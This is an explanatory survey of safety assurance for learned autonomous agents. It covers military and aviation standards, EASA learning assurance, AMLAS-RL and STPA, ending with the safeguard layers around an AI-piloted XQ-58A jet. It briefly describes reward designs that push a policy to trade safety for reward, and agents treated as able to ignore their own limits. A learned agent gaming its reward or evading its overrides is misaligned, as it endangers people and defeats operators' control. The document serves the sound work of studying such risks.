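# Safety evaluation and risk management for learned autonomous agents

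## What conventional safety practice assumes, and what a learned agent changes

Safety evaluation and risk management for learned autonomous agents consist of finding out how such an agent could cause harm, deciding whether the harm is unlikely enough to accept, and checking that the decision was sound once the agent is in use. A learned agent chooses its own actions using a policy, which maps what it observes to what it does. The policy comes from training rather than written rules. Some drones, driverless cars and factory robots are learned agents, and so are programs that operate a computer on a user's behalf.

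Engineers have long managed the risks of dangerous machines in much the same way across industries. They identify hazards, rate how bad and how likely the resulting accidents are, and decide what risk is acceptable. They then derive requirements from that decision and verify the design against them. An authority approves the result, operators run it under set procedures, and investigators study whatever goes wrong. Each step depends on an assumption about the machine, usually that a person designed it and can explain the design.

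### From hazard to accepted risk

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) sets out the sequence for all military equipment. A hazard is a state of the system that, in bad enough conditions, leads to a loss such as injury or damage. Analysts look for hazards in the hardware, software, interfaces and intended environment, using accident data and experience with similar systems. They record each hazard in a tracking log that stays open for the life of the system.

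Each hazard then gets two grades. Severity runs from Catastrophic (a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of $10 million or more) down to Negligible (at worst an injury that costs no working day, or a loss under $100,000). Probability runs from Frequent to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. The two grades together give a risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
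|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A potential catastrophe is rated at least Medium risk, however improbable, unless the designers remove the hazard. Designers prefer to remove it. If they can't, they change the design to make the accident less likely or less severe. Their next options, in order, are devices that interrupt the accident, warnings, and finally signs, procedures and training.

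Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. The standard requires a designated authority to accept this risk before the program exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. If the risk is Serious or High, a representative of the users must also formally concur. The government keeps a record of the exact configuration the decision was based on. If accident reports later show that the risk was higher than anyone thought, the authority must decide again whether to accept it.

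In 2012, the Department of Defense conceded that the failure probability of a software function "cannot be based on historical data", and it used the software's degree of control in place of probability. The top category, "Autonomous", covers software with authority over hazardous hardware where nothing else can reliably detect an error and intervene. If such software could cause a catastrophe, the development program must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If the program skips this work, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High, and its manager must either fund the work or prepare a case for accepting the High risk. This reliance on analysis and testing in place of a measured failure rate matters for learned agents, because a trained policy contains very little design or code to analyse.

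### From requirement to code to test

Civil aviation makes the same substitution. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, describe how safety engineers classify the ways each aircraft function could fail and assign each failure a maximum probability per flight hour. The classification also sets a design assurance level, from A for the most critical software to E for software with no effect on safety. Their example is a small neural network that recognises which lamp someone has connected to an aircraft's electronics. If it gets the lamp's colour wrong, the effect is minor. If it mistakes another device for a lamp and powers it, it could start a fire, which they rate catastrophic. The level depends on how the network is used, so the same network would need Level D for cabin lighting and Level A for emergency lighting.

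The level determines how much evidence a developer must produce under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. According to the toolmaker Rapita Systems, each system requirement must trace down to high-level software requirements, then to low-level requirements, then to source code, and all code must trace back up. Engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. Level D requires no structural coverage. Level C requires every statement to run at least once, and Level B also requires every decision to come out each way. Level A also requires tests showing that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, suppose a rule deploys the spoilers if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is idle. Level B needs two tests, one where the spoilers deploy and one where they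 do not. Level A needs three, one where the spoilers deploy and one for each condition where it alone blocks deployment.

Code that no requirement-based test reaches is suspect, since it may do something nobody asked for. DO-178C gives little rationale for why these practices should make an aircraft safe, so the NASA researcher Holloway reconstructed one in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*. He found that a separate safety process must already have put everything that safety needs into the requirements. Software that meets the requirements is then safe enough. Holloway adds that correctness implies safety only when the requirements are complete in this way.

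The approach has a good record. When Holloway wrote, investigators had attributed no fatal airliner accident to a software error. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which came later, the flight-control software did roughly what its specification called for, and the problem was the specification. Even so, Graydon and Holloway caution in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that researchers know little about whether the standards themselves work.

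Some industries require the developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case can depend on assumptions that it doesn't defend. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) gives the example of a developer who concludes that all identified hazards have been eliminated, but who may have assumed without argument that all credible hazards were identified.

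### How training produces a policy

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called the reward after each action. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters, typically the weights of a neural network, to raise the total reward that the agent can expect:

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards, γ is a factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. In supervised learning, the other common method, the algorithm fits the model to examples with known answers, such as images that people have labelled.

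Three agents serve as recurring examples. The first is an uncrewed aircraft flown by a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which takes in the aircraft's position, speed and nearby traffic and outputs control and thrust commands. The second is a driverless taxi that uses trained models to recognise other road users and choose manoeuvres. The third is a software agent built on a language model, which can use tools to read and write files, run commands, browse the web and send messages to pursue a goal that a user typed in.

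### Where the assumptions give way

Verification compares what a system does with a written specification of what it should do. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) note that a learned system's nearest equivalent to a specification is the choice of data and training objective, and they ask what is left to verify against. The US Federal Aviation Administration identifies the same gap in traceability in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which explains that training breaks the links between levels of requirements because the lowest level is now the network itself. The network may hold thousands of weights that do simple arithmetic, and nobody can trace any of them to a requirement.

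Unlike a specification, a reward can let an agent trade safety for performance. Suppose the designers of the uncrewed aircraft award points for fast deliveries and deduct 1,000 for a collision. A shortcut that earns 10 extra points per flight and causes one more collision in every 1,000 flights loses only 1 point per flight on average, so training will push the policy towards the shortcut. A requirement to keep clear of obstacles would not allow this trade. The designers can raise the penalty, but only for events they thought of.

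Part of the difficulty comes from autonomy itself rather than from learning. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) observe that people can only partly define the goals that autonomous systems pursue. A person driving from York to London works out the details on the way, but the developer of a driverless car leaves them to the car, even if its rules are written by hand.

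Conventional analysis also assumes that parts fail in known ways. In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers work out what would follow if each component failed. A trained policy can cause a loss even when the computer is working and the weights are exactly those the developer shipped, because it can choose the wrong action for the situation. The FAA accepts that the anomalous behaviour of such a component "may not be identified, or even identifiable". McDermid and colleagues separate errors in the system's picture of the world from decisions that would be bad even with a perfect picture, and they propose a safety analysis for each. Ordinary software also fails without wearing out, and its bugs can be just as surprising. But an engineer who finds a bug can usually identify the faulty line and work out what else it affected, which is seldom possible with a weight.

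Failure rates seem easier to estimate for a learned component than for ordinary software, because the developer can run the component on ten thousand test images and count the mistakes. But the count holds only for conditions like those of the test, and it can mislead under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. Suppose the taxi's detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 20% in fog. If 1% of encounters happen in fog, it misses about 0.3% overall. If 30% do, it misses about 6%, twenty times as many, even though its weights have not changed. Kroll and Berzins hold that performance in the real world is "necessarily lower" than laboratory estimates. That seems too strong, since a fleet could encounter easier conditions than those in its test set, but developers should not count on that. Unlike a mere classifier, an agent also changes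 the situation it faces next, so an early mistake can lead it into states that training hardly covered.

The usual answer is to fix an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system is meant and approved to operate. For the taxi, these might be certain streets, speeds and weather. Claims about the agent then hold only within the domain. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) recommends continuous monitoring in service to detect when inputs drift from the training data. McDermid and colleagues think it is unrealistic to assume a system will always stay inside its domain, so its designers also have to plan for what it does outside it.

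Structural test coverage means little for a neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% structural coverage. Testers therefore lose the coverage gaps that may expose unintended functions in conventional code. They have to test across the space of possible inputs instead, which they cannot exhaust for camera images or typed instructions. The FAA suggests extensive stress testing of the component, along with further tests of the system and the aircraft.

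The mismatch between conventional safety practice and learned systems can be small when little is at stake. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early project in which Collins Aerospace and the FAA agreed on how to show compliance for a compact neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Because the pilot always decides, the function sits at Level D, where DO-178C requires no structural coverage. The project therefore did not have to address the hardest part of the problem.

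Finally, approval presumes that the approved item stays the same. The FAA distinguishes learned systems, whose parameters are fixed at release, from learning systems, which keep changing in use. The developer of a learned system may retrain it on data from service, but each new version must go through safety assurance again, which limits how often the system can be updated. The FAA sees no way to qualify every version of a learning system, so assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA still regards such assurance as a research topic. The software agent's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed, because its operator can add a tool, rewrite its standing instructions or let it keep notes from earlier sessions.

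### What survives of the old practice

Few of these writers want to replace existing safety practice. McDermid and colleagues argue that established safety principles still apply to autonomous systems but that the methods need supplementing. The FAA expects its existing regulations to work for frozen models because they state goals: equipment must perform its intended function, and the designer must reduce the effects of failure to an acceptable level. However, it considers the current software guidance inadequate for showing that a learned system meets these goals.

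Aviation is starting to fill the gap with the easier cases. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European regulator, EASA, will at first accept no learned components at Level A or B. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft standard for machine learning in aviation whose first issue covers only frozen models from supervised learning, up to Level C. Reinforcement learning is left to the second issue. Even the draft therefore does not cover the uncrewed aircraft described above. The committee was aiming to publish the first issue in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026. On the military side, DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard but that whether to revise it was not yet decided.

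### What can be listed in advance

The three agents strain the old sequence to different degrees, depending on how much an analyst can write down before the agent runs.

An analyst can list a good deal about the uncrewed aircraft, but not the paths that its policy will choose. The aircraft has a handful of controls, well-understood physics govern its motion, and the only losses to consider are hitting the ground, hitting another aircraft and leaving its permitted airspace. The FAA considers small uncrewed aircraft ideal for gaining early experience, and suggests that Level D may be enough for them even where a fault could lead to loss of control.

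The taxi also has few controls, and most of its possible losses are familiar from a century of road accidents, but the situations it can encounter are endless. McDermid and colleagues think hazards in such complex surroundings can realistically be identified only scenario by scenario, which leaves the analyst to argue that the scenarios are sufficient. Even a requirement that everyone thought of, such as giving way to emergency services, can fail in practice. McDermid and colleagues cite a 2023 crash of a driverless Cruise vehicle in San Francisco as a sign that driverless cars do not always give way.

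For the software agent, even the possible actions are hard to list. A command line accepts any command, a message can contain any text, and the consequences depend on which systems the operator has connected. The lowest category of software control in MIL-STD-882E, "No Safety Impact", covers software that neither commands safety-significant hardware nor supplies safety-significant information. Software in this category needs no safety analysis, however severe the outcome could be. Read literally, the standard could place an agent that handles only a company's records and payments in this category, even though it counts a loss of $10 million as catastrophic.

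### Six views and four questions

There are six views on how the practice should change. Aviation regulators and standards committees mostly favour learning assurance, in which developers justify trust in the learned component by showing that they managed its data, training and verification well. Users of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control as well as broken parts, would examine the whole system of people, software and machinery that controls the agent. Advocates of runtime assurance would not trust the policy and would rely on a separately verified monitor and backup to override it before it reaches a hazard. Others would approve the agent on the basis of a safety case and keep reviewing that approval as data come in from service. Another approach ties safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which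 a developer commits to stronger protection. The most demanding view is that nobody should use a dangerous agent until someone has proved it safe or put a numerical bound on the harm it could do.

Learned agents raise four questions for conventional safety practice. Can analysts identify hazards before the agent acts, when its behaviour has no written specification? How much can testing before deployment show about rare events or conditions the tests left out? Do limits, monitors and human supervisors work as well in practice as they do in theory? Does an approval remain valid after retraining and updates, or does each new version need its own?

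## Certifying the learned component through the way it was developed

Since nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements, aviation regulators look for evidence in the data, the training and the tests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this learning assurance. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) defines the term as the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance. It must also perform well on inputs absent from its training data (generalisation) and when conditions are poor or inputs are disturbed (robustness).

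The case for this approach is that bad behaviour in a trained component usually has a cause in its development. Suppose a network guides an aircraft to a runway using a camera. Its developers may have filmed only in summer, labelled taxiways as runways, or let test images slip into the training set, which inflates the test score. They may also have changed the network's outputs when they compressed it to fit the aircraft's computer. An auditor can look for all of these mistakes without understanding the network's weights. The approach also keeps most of aviation's existing practice, because engineers still derive the component's safety requirements from the hazards of the aircraft and still test the finished system against them.

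### The W-shaped process

Engineers draw conventional development as a V, with requirements running down the left side in increasing detail, code at the bottom, and tests running up the right side. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes how EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing neural networks for aircraft, turned the V into a W in a joint project that ended in 2020. The W has two low points because developers in effect build the model twice, once when they train it and again when they convert it to run on the aircraft.

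The developer starts with requirements, as for any aircraft system, but has to add a precise ODD for the learned component. For the landing camera, the ODD would give ranges for brightness, contrast and blur as well as for altitude and weather, and show which ranges depend on others. The developer also specifies where the data must come from, how people must label them, how accurate they must be, and how to keep anyone from corrupting them in storage.

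Next, the developer collects and labels the data and divides them into three sets. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights using the training set, the developer compares candidate networks on the validation set, and nobody uses the test set until the chosen network is ready for verification. Developers can easily lose this separation by changing the data or the settings after a poor test result. They have then learned something from the test, and EASA warns that they may need a new test set.

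Before training starts, the developer records the network's architecture, the learning algorithm, the quantity the algorithm will minimise and the performance expected on each data set. The developer must also confirm that the system cannot keep learning in service, because EASA does not yet accept systems that do. Training may take many rounds, and the developer must show that the process is reproducible.

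Once the trained network passes its tests, engineers freeze it, remove the parts used only for training, convert it to a format that the aircraft's computer can run and often simplify its arithmetic. Any of these changes could alter its behaviour, so they run the test set again on the converted network. In 2024 EASA conceded that graphics processors would need hardware guidance that did not yet exist. A final review of the verification work confirms that the data sets covered the ODD and that every requirement had a test.

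### Whether the data are complete and representative

The ODD serves much of the purpose for a learned component that traceability serves for code, so certification depends heavily on defining the ODD well and covering it with data. Researchers are still working out how to define it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a way to derive a component's ODD from a description of how people will use the whole system, with collision avoidance as the example.

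To check coverage, EASA suggests dividing each parameter of the ODD into intervals and counting the examples in every combination. Six parameters with ten intervals each already give a million combinations. For the final check on performance, EASA asks only for coverage of all pairs of parameters, which means 15 pairs with 100 combinations each, or 1,500 in total. Covering these is feasible, but a network could pass and still fail when three conditions coincide, such as low sun, a wet runway and a dirty lens.

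A data set is complete if it contains enough examples of every condition, and representative if it contains each condition as often as the aircraft will meet it. It can be hard for one data set to be both. If 1% of landings happen in fog, a representative test set of 10,000 images has only 100 with fog, and a network that fails on 2% of foggy images has about a 13% chance of getting all 100 right. Adding foggy images gives a better estimate of the error rate in fog but distorts the overall error rate, unless the developer reweights the results.

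EASA commissioned a two-year study of practical methods from Airbus Protect, the testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. In *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues examined three uses: transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting aircraft damage in photographs and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. They identified more than fifteen factors that influence the completeness and representativeness of a data set, but no method they tested could isolate even a subset of them. All the methods remained "fuzzy" and needed rigorous expert analysis, and the experiments on speech gave no helpful results. The team still found the work encouraging and dismissed few methods, but the report does not give developers a number that shows a data set is good enough.

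### Whether the network will work on new inputs

EASA also asks developers for a generalisation bound, which is a limit on how far the error rate in operation can differ from the error rate in training. Such a limit always comes with some probability of being wrong. One bound that EASA quotes from statistical learning theory is

G < √[(d·ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where G is the gap between the two error rates, N is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The remaining term, d, is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern this type of model can fit. More data tighten the bound, and a more complex model loosens it.

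For a small network with d = 10,000 and δ = 1%, a million training examples limit the gap to 23 percentage points, which is useless for a landing system. A hundred million examples limit it to about 3 points. The developer would need roughly 170 billion to limit it to a tenth of a point.

EASA accepts that bounds of this kind are often too loose for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data. For now, it lets developers ignore the model's complexity and estimate the error from a large test set. With 100,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, puts the true error rate within about half a percentage point of the measured one, with 99% confidence. This holds only if the test images are a fair sample of what the aircraft will encounter, so the developer still has to solve the problem of representative data.

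To test robustness, developers change the training data or the inputs and measure how much the results change. They retrain on slightly altered data to see whether they get a similar network. They add sensor noise to inputs from across the ODD. They also test in snow and fog, on inputs from outside the ODD, and on "adversarial" inputs, found by searching for ones that may cause mistakes. A mathematical proof could cover many disturbances at once, but in 2024 EASA considered proof methods limited to small regions around particular inputs.

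### How the demands grow with criticality

The evidence required depends on the component's assurance level, as it does for conventional software. EASA requires some objectives at certain levels and leaves them to the developer's discretion at others. For the most demanding combinations of objective and level, it requires them "with independence", which in aviation means that someone other than the person who did the work must verify it. The test set for a highly critical component must share no examples with the other data sets, but EASA may tolerate some overlap for a less critical one.

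The demands also grow with the system's authority. At EASA's AI Level 1, the system assists a human who makes every decision. At Level 2, it can decide and act, but a human oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, it has full authority, and a human either monitors it remotely or plays no part. Authority is separate from criticality, so a system that only advises a pilot can still be highly critical.

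EASA initially excludes Levels A and B because it is not yet ready to rely on these objectives where failures would be most serious. For unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels, it will accept only Level D. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes develop an item to a lower level because independent items back it up. EASA does not allow this inside a learned component, so designers cannot use it to get around these limits.

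### AMLAS and agents that learn by trial and error

Researchers at the University of York and their colleagues have developed a similar method for use beyond aviation, called Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Its six stages are scoping the component's role in safety, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage the developer fills in a template for a written argument and attaches the evidence. These arguments later go into the safety case. If a stage fails, the developer may have to return to an earlier one.

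The original version of AMLAS is for supervised learning. Its data stage produces data sets that should be relevant (for example, the images come from the same model of camera as the product will use), accurate (at least three experts check each skin lesion label), balanced (a weather forecaster learns from about the same number of records for each month) and complete (a security camera's data include both day and night).

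Reinforcement learning has no fixed data set to inspect, because the agent generates its own data by acting, and the situations it encounters depend on its current policy. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) therefore replaces the data sets with three plans, in a version called AMLAS-RL. The training plan covers the choice of simulator, how each training run starts and ends, and how the team will track progress. The internal test plan describes how the developers will evaluate their own candidates. An independent team writes the verification plan, which focuses on finding when the agent fails, and the developers do not see it while they work.

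The four properties then apply to the simulator and the training plan. The simulator must reproduce real dynamics accurately, cover the whole operating environment and give the agent the kind of input its real sensors will supply. The training plan must make the agent explore widely and revisit situations where necessary.

Imrie and colleagues work through the example of a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. It has to reach a goal in an area with eight unsafe zones and one obstacle, all placed at random. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep. The scoping stage produces three safety requirements:

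- **SR1:** the vehicle reaches the goal with energy left with a probability of at least 0.6.
- **SR2:** it spends no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, since longer exposure could damage the goods.
- **SR3:** it collides with the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1, since recovering a damaged vehicle puts workers at risk.

Because the policy controls the whole vehicle, these requirements apply to it unchanged. A policy that only steered a car would need its own requirements, derived from the car's.

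The training plan consists of 500 runs, each of which ends at the goal, at a collision or after 500 timesteps. This time limit is twice as long as the energy would last, which gives the agent more time to explore. The developers reward the agent for getting closer to the goal and penalise it 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting the obstacle. After training, they run 1,000 trials. The verification team then runs 500 random trials and another 250 in which the vehicle starts 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also builds a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle from 5,000 further trials and uses model-checking software to calculate the chance of each outcome.

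| | Requirement | Developers' trials | Random verification trials | Trials starting near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | At most 20 per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passes everything except the trials that start near the obstacle, where it fails to meet SR1 and SR2. Imrie and colleagues recommend revising the plans before deployment. The process worked here because a hidden plan aimed at a difficult situation revealed a weakness that the average over 1,500 random trials had obscured.

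These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, though. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59%, which is too low, would still reach the goal in at least 600 of 1,000 trials about a quarter of the time. The 57.6% result comes from only 250 trials, so it does not clearly show a shortfall. SR2 limits the time in unsafe zones on each mission, but both teams compare it with an average. Many missions could have exceeded the limit of 20 timesteps even when the average was 15.5, although an average of 23.5 does prove that at least one mission exceeded it.

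The published example also contains errors. In the properties for the model checker, Imrie and colleagues swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so the properties as written require the vehicle to crash at least 60% of the time. Their reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward collisions. These errors are probably only in the write-up, since the reported results fit the intended meaning. An outsider can spot them only because AMLAS-RL makes developers write these details down, which is an advantage of the method.

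Developers design the reward during the training stage, but the reward affects what the agent explores and so changes the data they planned for earlier. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap between stages to future work, along with a trial on a physical robot.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

EASA has not yet issued general binding rules for learning assurance. Its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared in November 2025. EASA presents it as a response to the European Union's AI Act and as a framework that could later extend across aviation. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and supervised and unsupervised learning, and reinforcement learning and generative AI will follow.

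The consultation was due to close in February 2026. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) listed the first proposal but no second one in a summary of its work for a conference in September 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that same month that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas.

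The concept paper is further ahead. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit knowledge) and AI Level 3. Comments closed on 12 August, and in September EASA still described it as proposed. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the proposal's opening chapters, developers could lower the required assurance level by one if they showed that a system makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. If that reading is right, EASA would credit a system for the accidents it prevents as well as count those it causes.

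Issue 03 is the most relevant document to follow for the uncrewed aircraft described earlier. The aircraft's policy comes from reinforcement learning and flies without a pilot's supervision, and either fact alone puts it outside NPA 2025-07. The draft industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, will not cover it soon, because the committee is handling reinforcement learning in a separate gap analysis. The standard's delay also affects EASA, which plans to refine its accepted methods of compliance as the standard progresses.

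The FAA works out with each applicant how a particular system can meet existing regulations, as it did with Collins Aerospace. The resulting approach fits that system, but other developers learn less about what the FAA will accept from them. In Europe, developers can read EASA's objectives years in advance, but some objectives may require evidence that nobody can yet produce. EASA warned in 2024 that current technology might not meet all of them.

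The difference between EASA and the FAA is one of emphasis. EASA already applies its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, according to its *AI Roadmap 2.0* (2023). The FAA also belongs to the group that helped draft NPA 2025-07, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. In June 2026 the two agencies said that their leaders would regularly review certification pathways and flight deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

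### Whether a good process shows good behaviour

The main objection to learning assurance is that a developer can follow every step and still produce an agent that does something dangerous. Passengers' safety depends on how the aircraft behaves, and development records show only that its developers were careful. The delivery vehicle is a small example, because its developers carried out their plan and their own tests passed, yet the policy did badly near the obstacle.

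Defenders of learning assurance can reply that conventional software assurance has the same gap, since DO-178C sets objectives for how people develop and check a program but no failure rate that the program must achieve. Regulators approve airliners on this basis despite Graydon and Holloway's doubts about the evidence for such standards. Anyone who rejects learning assurance because it rests on process should have the same doubts about DO-178C.

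This is a good reply to critics who want a kind of proof that aviation has never had, but it does not show that the new process deserves as much trust as the old one. Engineers can read conventional code and remove a function that no requirement explains, whereas they can mostly only sample a network's behaviour. Conventional development also has a record of decades of flights. EASA excludes Levels A and B partly because operational experience is limited, and it expects developers to use other safeguards for the residual risk when they cannot understand enough of how a model works.

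Learning assurance produces evidence about behaviour, including error rates on a test set, noise tests and trials that start next to an obstacle, so the objection also goes too far in treating it as paperwork. Its weak point is that the tested situations may not represent the ones the agent will meet, and Galibert and colleagues found no method that establishes whether they do without expert judgement.

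How much this matters depends on the component. In the collision-avoidance case, the network is meant to reproduce existing lookup tables, so developers can measure how closely its output matches every entry. Developers have no such tables for the landing camera, but they can at least describe runways, weather and light.

Learning assurance is hardest to apply to software agents. An agent's developer often starts from a language model that another company trained. Under EASA's objectives for reused models, the developer would compare the domain the model was made for with the new one, and check that adequate technical documentation is available. But a general-purpose language model has no narrow domain to compare, and the developer can seldom inspect the training data. Without that access, the developer can only test the finished model, and learning assurance adds little to those tests.

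## Analysing the whole system that controls the agent

A developer who cannot inspect a model's training can still decide what the model may control, who watches it and who can switch it off. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas of MIT think safety depends mainly on decisions like these. In their view, an accident happens when the people, software and procedures around a process fail to keep it within safe bounds. This can happen because a part breaks, a display is confusing or nobody wrote a necessary procedure. A learned agent is one controller among several in such a system, so analysts can study how the others constrain it without examining its internals.

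### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In their handbook on STPA, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe accidents in which no component failed. The Mars Polar Lander was supposed to shut down its descent engines as soon as sensors in its legs detected touchdown. Unfolding the legs also triggered the sensors. Engineers expected this effect, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

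In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev aircraft landed so softly in a crosswind that its landing gear switches did not register weight on the wheels. The thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after touchdown, therefore stayed locked, as they were designed to do in the air. The pilots assumed that the reversers would deploy as usual and applied high engine power. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

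Conventional hazard analysis can easily miss such accidents because it looks for failures. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards from each component's failure, while a fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a brake and its backup each fail on one landing in 10,000. If they fail independently, the tree puts the chance of both failing at one in 100 million landings. But if both brakes need a signal from the same weight switch, a soft landing can disable them both while every part is working. The tree will include soft landings only if an analyst thinks to add them.

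### How STPA works

STPA starts with the losses that the people affected would find unacceptable. These can include deaths, leaked information or a failed mission, so the method also covers software agents that control no dangerous machinery. Analysts then list the hazards that could lead to each loss, usually no more than ten, and turn each hazard into a constraint. For example, the hazard that two aircraft come too close together becomes the constraint that they must stay a minimum distance apart.

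Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. In the handbook's main example, pilots control a braking computer, which controls the wheel brakes. Each controller has a way of choosing commands and a "process model", which is its picture of what it controls. The analysts don't assume that commands are obeyed or that feedback is accurate. Sometimes drawing the diagram is enough to reveal a controller that lacks the feedback it needs.

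The analysts then take each command in turn and look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

| Form | Example for an automatic brake |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The computer does not brake after landing |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The computer brakes during a normal take-off |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The computer starts braking too long after touchdown |
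| Stopped too soon or held too long | The computer releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Every entry has to state the context, since the same command can be necessary on landing and dangerous on take-off. Analysts also reverse each entry to get a constraint on the controller. For example, the computer must brake within a set time after touchdown.

Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a correct command might have no effect. The computer might fail to brake because it has lost power or because its rules are wrong. It might register the aircraft as still flying because the wheels are sliding on a wet runway and turning too slowly to indicate a landing. Designers would need a different remedy for each cause.

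The same analysis applies to people and machines. Bowers and Thomas, in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, give the example of a drone that abandons a landing when it is too low on fuel to do so safely. Its software has inferred a strong crosswind from the aircraft's sideways slip at altitude. The remote operator has a report that the wind on the ground is fine, so they expect the drone to land and don't order it to. Both decisions are reasonable given the information available to each. The designers had left out a crosswind measurement because they considered it redundant.

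### The XQ-58A flight tests

The 40th Flight Test Squadron of the US Air Force, where Ryan Bowers works, used STPA on a learned agent before flying it. On 25 July 2023, agents trained by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) flew an uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie jet in Florida. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported in *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* (2023) that the flight lasted three hours.

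The agents received the state of the aircraft, its safety limits and information about other objects. They commanded the throttle, the rate of roll and the acceleration that pulls the nose up or down. They had learned in simulation. Separate programs had developed the agents and the aircraft.

The STPA team did not try to predict what the agents would do. It treated them as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safeguards around them could cope. There were three layers:

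| Layer | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | It disables the agent if speed or altitude goes outside set limits. It also clips each of the agent's commands to a minimum and maximum. |
| Agent | Its developers trained it in simulation to stay within limits. It disables itself if it exceeds them. |
| Test procedures | The remote pilot can disable the agent at any time, and must do so if the aircraft exceeds an abort limit. The team is briefed on unsafe things the agent might do. |

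Taken literally, the black-box assumption means the agent could do anything, including act contrary to its training and fail to disable itself. The analysis therefore couldn't count the agent's own layer as protection, and the aircraft and the people would have to provide enough protection without it.

In the control structure, a test conductor directs the team by voice and can end a test. The remote pilot can fly the aircraft, turn autonomy mode on or off and start a recovery. An autonomy operator loads the agent's tasks, and a chase pilot watches from a crewed aircraft nearby. The agent sends its commands to the aircraft's flight computer, which moves the control surfaces. When the agent stops flying, an automatic manoeuvre levels the aircraft, steadies its speed and hands control to the remote pilot.

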